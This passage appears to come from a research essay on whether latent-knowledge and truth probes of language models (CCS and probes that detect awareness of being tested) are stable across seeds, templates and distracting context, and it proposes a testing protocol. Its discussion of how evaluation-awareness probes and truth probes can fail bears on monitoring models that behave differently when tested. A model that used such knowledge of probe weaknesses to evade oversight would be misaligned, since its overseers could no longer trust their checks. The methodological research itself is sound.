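Labels don't guarantee validity either, because the two classes in a test set may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Noël checked this for probes that predict whether a model recognises a test. In the test set, the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" prompts are real user requests.

A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not trained on. It used 725 word features and no language model activations. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, and training on shuffled labels gave about 0.515.

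A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects awareness of being tested. The classifier isn't necessarily a better detector, since it learned from labels that the probes never saw.

Noël's other control removed the content from the direction itself. One published probe averages the activation differences between two versions of each of 204 questions, which differ only in the answer letter. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the control is

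d = (1/204) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The published direction sets every sᵢ to +1. Random signs keep the same activations and scoring rule but remove any consistent link to the concept.

Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, and exceeded them in two of the eight cases. With one format, one model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control. With the other format, two other models passed that test.

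Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence that the models represent being tested, not that the models lack such a representation. The probes don't measure truth, so the percentages don't apply to CCS, where the random-probe floor has a similar purpose. But the problem can affect any probe. If the two classes differ in format, a probe that detects the format will score well on every new sample from the same source, and its stability will look like success.

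### When a probe's answer should change

Instability can also be misleading, because changing the prompt may change what the model computes. CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear when models do this. A model might evaluate a claim when prompted to judge it but not when the claim appears in passing. A good truth probe would then work on the first prompt and fail on the second.

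The way models learn about truth may also make their representation of it depend on context. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps the model predict this text, so training tends to produce a truth direction. Real models may not learn the same way, but if they do, surrounding statements would probably affect their truth directions.

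Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models respond to such statements. They proposed answers to school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest days come in June or December. They placed a premise before each answer, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and described the premise as correct or incorrect. Two control conditions replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated statement.

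The table gives results for supervised logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B. The first four rows are average probabilities that the proposed answer is correct. Without any premise, the average over all answers was 0.50.

| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer, premise "correct" | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supported answer, premise "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.60 |
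| Contradicted answer, premise "incorrect" | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted answer, premise "correct" | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Effect of random characters ÷ effect of premise | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Effect of unrelated statement ÷ effect of premise | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The model may already know which answers are right, so the gap between supported and contradicted answers may not be due entirely to the premises. Comparing "correct" with "incorrect" premises for the same kind of answer avoids this problem. For the probe trained without premises, switching between the two moved the average by 0.19 for supported answers and 0.17 for contradicted ones, in the expected directions.

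However, random characters affected this probe about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the ratio of the random characters' effect to the relevant premise's effect, but partly because relevant premises then had a larger effect. Some of the "unrelated" statements may also have been slightly relevant, since they came from a list of candidate premises that annotators had rejected.

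Greater stability between training runs did not solve this. CCS did not converge consistently on these data, so Schouten and colleagues developed a variant called Contrast-Consistent Reflection. It searches for a direction that makes the activations of a statement and its negation mirror images. This variant converged more consistently, but when trained without premises, its highest accuracy at any layer was 63%. At that layer, random characters had 1.04 times the effect of a relevant premise, and unrelated statements had 1.22 times.

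The right response to a premise isn't always obvious. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after a supporting premise described as correct. If the text instead calls that premise incorrect, a model that relies on the text might give 0.4, while a model that relies on its own knowledge that the premise is true should still give 0.8. Both responses are coherent. On the science questions, the probes behaved more like the model that relies on the text, and instruction tuning moved the later layers of OLMo further in that direction. On Llama-2-7B, every layer with above-chance accuracy also seemed to be sensitive to premises.

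Schouten and colleagues also changed Llama-2-13B's activations directly. When they moved the activations for a premise towards "false", the probability of an answer the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the direction has a role in the model's reasoning, but they measured that probability with the same direction, so the result doesn't show that the model's output changed.

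Context can also change the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the directions with and without context in four models. The two were roughly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. The paper cites Bao and colleagues, who found consistent truth directions in more capable models, so capability may matter too.

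### If it were knowledge, would wording matter?

Farquhar and colleagues argued that an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference to a probe that detects knowledge. The argument needs four premises:

1. Both prompts ask the same question.
2. The model's knowledge of the answer is the same in both cases.
3. The model works out the answer both times and represents it where the probe reads.
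4. A probe that detects knowledge can read that answer both times.

If all four hold, the probe should give the same answer to both prompts. How much a changed answer counts against the probe therefore depends on the kind of change.

| Change to the prompt | Premise most open to doubt | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3, if the new wording is unfamiliar | Probably a fault in the probe or the model |
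| Instruction to be literal | 1 and 3 | Little on its own |
| Role-play | 1 and 3 | The probe may follow the character's view |
| Relevant new evidence | 2 | The change may be correct |

The argument is strongest for a simple paraphrase, because a model that can answer one wording can normally answer the other.

An instruction to be literal can change the question. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" correctly describes the superstition but is not literally true. The instruction may also lead the model to check a claim it otherwise wouldn't have checked. Farquhar and colleagues also trained new probes for each template, so training may have found a different feature even if the model represented the truth equally well with every template.

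In role-play, the model's knowledge stays the same but "true" becomes ambiguous. If the prompt asks the model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and the probe rates "The Earth is flat" as true, the probe may be correctly detecting what is true for the character. But it still fails for someone who wants to know when a model says things it knows to be false.

Whether new evidence violates the second premise depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge means only what the weights encode, evidence in the prompt doesn't change it. But a probe that ignored such evidence would be of little use in the tampered-camera example, where the model has to work out what a particular plan would do.

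Even when all four premises hold, a probe that is unaffected by wording may not have found what the model knows, because a probe that follows Alice is also unaffected by wording.

### Stability among other standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a degree. The last column applies them to the probe that follows Alice.

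| Standard | Requirement | Probe that follows Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Fails if her opinions are random |
| Coherence | Logically consistent, with the same answer when a sentence is rephrased | Can pass for negation and rephrasing |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects | Unknown |
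| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Unknown |

Stability under paraphrase is part of coherence, and stability across subjects is uniformity. Agreement between seeds isn't on the list because it concerns the search for a representation, not the representation itself. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be over time. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, but are reluctant to require stability while training changes the model's weights.

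They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. In their earlier tests, adding negated statements to a set of common facts lowered the accuracy of supervised probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. So the original high accuracy had not shown that the probes detected truth. Coherence is not enough because other properties also satisfy it, such as whether most people in the West believe a sentence.

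Burns and colleagues found some evidence of uniformity. CCS trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. However, their usual scoring chose the better sign for each test set. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction whose sign changes with the subject as a different way of reading the representation, so a fair test of uniformity would fix the sign in advance. They would, though, accept a method that reads different layers for different sentences if it worked across many subjects.

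To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This is harder for truth than for grammar, because a model can use a true belief to inform or to deceive. The Alice feature might even pass this test, since a model told that everyone copies Alice's answers has a reason to rely on her opinion.

Only accuracy exposed the error, and only because Farquhar and colleagues made Alice's opinions random. If she had been right 95% of the time, a probe that predicted her opinions would have been 95% accurate as well as stable and coherent. The problem would have appeared only on the questions she got wrong, and finding those requires knowing the right answers.

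## What standard of stability should a method meet before its results are trusted?

The standard should depend on the claim. One accurate probe is enough to show that a model's activations contain some information, but it is weak evidence that the probe will work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

| Claim | What must vary | Statistic that matters | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
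| The information can be read somewhere in this model | Test questions | Accuracy of the chosen probe on new questions | Random probes do as well after the same search |
| Method A beats method B | Seeds, data splits, templates and datasets, plus models if the claim is general | Paired difference | A's lead often disappears or reverses |
| Model X scores higher than model Y | Templates above all, then questions and software | Ranking across templates | The order depends on the template |
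| This probe can be relied on for questions nobody can check | Everything the user can't control, including wording, topic and other people's opinions | Worst case, and agreement on individual questions | The probe is often wrong under one realistic condition |

The first claim is the easiest to support, because the probe only has to work at one layer with one template, even if it fails elsewhere. The main risk is luck, since trying 30 layers, 9 templates and 10 seeds gives 2,700 chances of a high score. To guard against this, a researcher can choose the probe on one set of labelled questions, test it on another, and put random probes through the same search.

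This claim can also hold when a method finds only part of the information. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. But removing the direction that CCS had found on UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of new CCS probes only from 92% to 91%.

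The second claim requires testing both methods under the same conditions. Suppose A scores 80%, 70% and 60% with three templates, and B scores 77%, 67% and 57% with the same three. A beats B by 3 points every time, even though that difference looks negligible next to each method's standard deviation of 10 points.

If the third claim compares two particular models, the share of templates on which X leads is easy to interpret. A lead on 14 of 20 templates is weak evidence that X is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

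Average accuracy isn't enough to support the fourth claim. A probe could be 95% accurate overall because it is always right with 19 templates and always wrong with the twentieth, and without labels the user can't tell which template is the bad one. Testing can only limit this risk. If a probe passes on 20 randomly chosen templates, up to 14% of all such templates could still make it fail (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 templates without a failure. Neither limit applies if someone is looking for wording that makes the probe fail.

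Unsupervised methods offer some reason for optimism here. They train without labels, so training treats questions people can check the same way as questions they can't. Success on checkable questions is therefore some evidence about the others, although the model may represent the two kinds differently. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers a partial test, because experimenters who know the answers can choose to train probes only where the model is truthful and then test them where its output is untrustworthy.

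### Proposals for probes

Farquhar and colleagues propose their tests with random words and Alice's opinion as sanity checks for future methods. These checks are most relevant to the fourth claim. The paper sets no pass mark, but a natural one is that accuracy should stay the same and agreement with a randomly assigned feature should stay near 50%. Passing rules out only the features that the tester added to the prompts.

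Roger recommends comparing CCS's accuracy with that of random probes instead of with 50%. This is a minimum requirement for the first two claims. Because random probes are a weak baseline, a new method should also beat top-component clustering.

Noël is mainly concerned with comparisons between models and recommends reporting the score for every framing, stating the software choices, and scoring directions that carry no information about the concept. The last of these gives a standardised result:

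z = (reported score − average control score) / standard deviation of control scores

Noël uses a threshold of z = 2. The published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211. With one prompt format the control averaged 0.148 and z was 2.07, but with another it averaged 0.206 and z was 0.18. The published score therefore passes or fails depending on the prompt format, which the original code didn't record.

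### Guidance from machine learning

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have studied seeds and data splits for longer. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems that find names in text. The first system had the higher published F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), at 91.21% compared with 90.94%. But the second had the higher median when they reran both with different seeds, at 90.81% over 41 seeds compared with 90.64% over 86 seeds for the first. Reimers and Gurevych recommend comparing distributions of scores rather than single scores.

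They also found that choosing the best run on development data was unreliable. For the second system, the correlation between development and test scores was only 0.23. The best run on development data scored 90.31% on the test data, while the second best scored 91.00%. This is a reason to doubt that choosing the run with the lowest loss out of ten CCS runs reliably gives an accurate probe, although the systems they tested were supervised and much larger than a probe.

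Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, focus on how many attempts went into a result. If half of a method's runs score 90% and half score 60%, the best of one run averages 75%, the best of two averages 82.5% and the best of ten averages almost 90%. A method can therefore look better just because its developers tried more often. They propose plotting the expected best score against the number of runs:

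E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here V is the score of one run, and the sum covers every score v that occurred. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later showed that the original estimator is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. For CCS, a more useful curve would show the accuracy of the lowest-loss run, since nobody can select by accuracy without labels.

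Dodge and colleagues also give a checklist that includes the number of runs, the method of choosing between them and the spread of scores. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported a distribution of scores, and none met every item.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed advice, based on measurements of sources of variation on five image, text and biology tasks. Resampling the data had the largest effect, while changing the initial weights usually produced less than half as much variance. Seeds may matter more for CCS. On one set of inference questions, seeds alone gave it a standard deviation of 14 points, about six times the sampling error of a 400-question test.

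They recommend randomising as many choices as possible, because runs that share a choice also share its error. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

If runs have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and each has variance V, the mean of 50 runs has a variance of 0.51V, about the same as the mean of two independent runs. In experiments that varied only the initial weights, extra runs never gave more precision than about two fully independent runs. Training CCS with 50 seeds on a single template has the same weakness.

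"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" proposes running methods A and B on the same data splits and counting how often A wins. A is considered better if the confidence interval for its probability of winning lies entirely above 0.5 and has an upper end above 0.75. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing one run of each method missed about 75%. The paper uses 0.75 because that value separated noise from published improvements on its five tasks, but it leaves the choice of threshold to the research community.

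### What justifies a numerical cut-off?

Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance*, part of an online framework for evaluating circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task), sets thresholds for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across seeds divided by the mean score. It treats a single seed as trustworthy if the coefficient is below 0.02. It recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation if the coefficient is between 0.02 and 0.08, and averaging over seeds or using more prompts if it is above 0.08. It gives no justification for these numbers.

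The result also depends on how a researcher expresses the score. The table illustrates this by applying the rule to the average CCS accuracy of 71.2% and its spread of 3.2 points, although that spread comes from varying the prompt template rather than the seed.

| Score | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 0.04 | Moderate |
| Accuracy above 50% | 21.2 points | 0.15 | High |
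| Error rate | 28.8% | 0.11 | High |

The seeds in this rule select which prompts to test rather than setting a probe's starting weights. Even if retraining always gave identical answers, a probe that is 71% accurate would have a coefficient of about 0.03 from sampling error if each seed drew 400 questions from a large pool. Each seed would need to draw about 1,000 questions for the coefficient to fall below 0.02.

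Mechanistic Validity also calls a difference between two circuits "not meaningful" if its sign changes in any of the seeds (20 by default). A circuit with a 95% chance of beating the other on each seed would fail this test 64% of the time. One with a 75% chance, the threshold Bouthillier and colleagues use, would almost always fail.

The target of 0.80 for the generalizability coefficient is also a convention, and Noël describes it as one. What it permits is easier to see as an error rate. If model effects and errors are normally distributed, a study with coefficient G puts a random pair of models in the wrong order with probability

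arccos(√G) / π

The correct order here is the one we would get by averaging over every possible template and question. About 15% of pairs are in the wrong order at a coefficient of 0.80, 10% at 0.90 and 3% at 0.99. At the coefficient of 0.018 that Noël found for one framing pair, the error rate is 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An error rate of 15% may be fine for choosing which models to study further, but it is high for deciding which of two models is safer to release.

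### A test protocol

The numbers in this protocol are examples, and a researcher should adjust them to the claim.

1. Write down the claim and what would count as failure before computing any scores. Noël recorded two predictions about the later model families before looking at the relevant data, and one of them turned out to be wrong.

2. Fix a set of 20 templates that ask the same question in different words, and save the exact prompt files and code. Set aside 8 templates and one model family until the method is final. One family can reveal a failure but can't show that the method works on models in general.

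3. Cross the other 12 templates with 20 seeds. This gives 240 probes for each dataset and model. Test each probe on all 12 templates, using questions it hasn't trained on, to show whether a failure comes from the seed, the training template or the test template. If the method normally pools templates, train that version with 20 seeds too.

4. Choose the layer and sign without test labels. The layer could be a fixed fraction of the model's depth. The sign could come from compound statements or a few labelled development questions, and it should then stay the same for every test set.

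5. Compare the probe with the random-probe floor and the supervised ceiling on the same new questions. Include the model's own answers and top-component clustering as well.

6. Add distracting words and opinions to some prompts, and reverse the meaning of some statements to check that the answer changes when it should.

7. Report every cell, meaning the score for each combination of template, seed, dataset and model. Publishing each probe's answer to each question is better still.

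8. Measure how often pairs of seeds and pairs of templates give the same answer to the same question. Two probes that are each 71% accurate would agree on 59% of questions even if their errors were independent, so agreement should be well above that.

9. Run the final method once on the held-out templates and model family, and report the result even if it is disappointing.

Eight held-out templates are enough to catch a common problem, but not to support the fourth claim. Even if all eight pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of failing templates is 31%.

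### How CCS does

The table compares published CCS results with this protocol. The evidence comes from Burns and colleagues unless the table names someone else. "Never measured" means no published study seems to report the result.

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Templates not written to suit the method | Passed | They adapted most of them from the earlier work that produced T0 |
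| Stable accuracy on held-out templates | Partly measured | They charted accuracy on each template after training on just one, but only for training sets of 1, 8 and 64 examples |
| Works on a new model family | Passed on easy data | Farquhar and colleagues got high accuracy on film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, but not on BoolQ |
| Templates crossed with seeds | Never measured | Training pooled the templates and kept one run of ten |
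| Layer chosen without test labels | Passed | They used the last layer, and chose between encoder and decoder by loss |
| Sign chosen without test labels | Failed | They kept the better sign for each test set |
| Every cell reported | Failed | The main results are averages, and the other nine runs are missing |
| Better than random probes | Passed on easy data | Roger found a clear advantage over a floor of 75% |
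| Compared with a supervised ceiling on new questions | Passed | CCS averaged 71.2%, against 83.7% for the ceiling |
| Unaffected by distracting text | Failed | Farquhar and colleagues found that probes followed Alice's opinion |
| Same answers from different seeds and templates | Never measured | Studies report accuracies and directions instead |

Some of these judgments apply only to the original experiments. For example, a later workshop paper used compound statements to set the probe's sign, and Farquhar and colleagues reported results for all 50 seeds.

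Published accuracies give a lower limit on how often seeds disagree, because two probes whose accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, for example, must give different answers to at least 10% of the questions. On the dataset ent_bank, CCS accuracy at the full stop ranged from 48% to 94%, so at least one pair of seeds disagreed on 46% or more of the questions, or 42% if the worse probe's sign were reversed. CCS would fail the last requirement on that dataset.

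Roger found 20 accurate CCS directions at right angles to one another. Burns replied that he would treat them as roughly equivalent if they sorted statements into the same two groups. This is another reason to measure individual answers, since counting how often the 20 probes give the same answer would test whether the directions meet that condition.

On easy datasets, the evidence is strong enough to support the first claim, that CCS can find information about the right answer in some models and does so better than random probes. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that CCS beats zero-shot answering. CCS won on four of the five models in the headline average, but with so few models the 95% interval for its success rate is 28% to 99%. It also beat top-component clustering on four of the five models, with an average lead of 1.1 points. The biggest gap in the evidence for the third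 claim is that the main results don't include scores for individual templates. CCS has already failed on the fourth claim, because probes ordinarily encounter prompts that contain an opinion.

### Objections to a strict standard

The protocol takes less computation than it may seem, because most of it goes to running the language model and extra seeds reuse the same activations. With 20 templates and ten datasets of 1,000 questions, each model has to process 400,000 texts, a little over twice as many as in the original CCS experiments. Storing one layer's activations takes about 3.3 gigabytes for a model with 4,096 numbers per token at 16-bit precision. Noël needed about six hours on one consumer graphics card for the ten main models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Testing with distracting text adds computation, but a few templates are enough for that test.

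Retuning a method for every run takes much more computing time. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 fully independent runs took 1,070 hours, while tuning once and randomising everything else took 21 hours. The faster design was less precise, but still much better than changing only the initial weights. For probes, the human work of writing 20 templates that all ask the same question may be harder to reduce than the computing time.

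Another objection is that no current method would pass, which is probably true for the fourth claim. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 kinds of supervised probe, including hybrids, that predict whether a model's own answers are reliable. When the training data differed from the test data, only one ever beat the probability that the model had assigned to its own short answer. It scored 0.59 against 0.57, on one model and under the mildest shift. Probes for long answers were mostly close to chance.

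Those were not truth probes, but they had labels, which CCS lacks. Earlier papers could report better results partly because they used easier tests. Of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one kind of change in the data, and 46% left out a strong unsupervised baseline.

The standard for the fourth claim should stay the same even if every method fails it, but such a result would be a reason not to apply that standard to everything. A probe that sometimes fails can still help people decide which transcripts to read first, since a person then checks the result. Running more seeds also makes researchers less likely to abandon a promising method because of one unlucky seed, a risk Reimers and Gurevych warn about.

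Models differ, so the protocol doesn't require a method to score the same on all of them. Comparing each score with the supervised ceiling helps to show whether the method is at fault, as CCS was on T0. The same comparison helps with templates, because a model may evaluate a statement under one wording but not another. A probe is still at fault if its errors follow an irrelevant opinion while the ceiling stays high.

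Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, which is the hardest objection to answer. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has a similar limit. It doesn't apply when researchers can reach a model only through an interface, because they can then vary only the test data. CCS results differ so much between models that success on open models is weak evidence about a closed one.

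The developer, or an evaluator with access to the model, would have to run the protocol. The developer could then publish every probe's answer to every question, without releasing the model's weights or activations, so that others could recalculate the accuracies, rankings and agreement rates. Noël could re-examine two earlier studies only because their authors had released detailed files, and found that two of the files stored their data in a different order from the rest. But published answers can't show whether the developer left out unfavourable runs, so checking for omissions would still require some access to the model.
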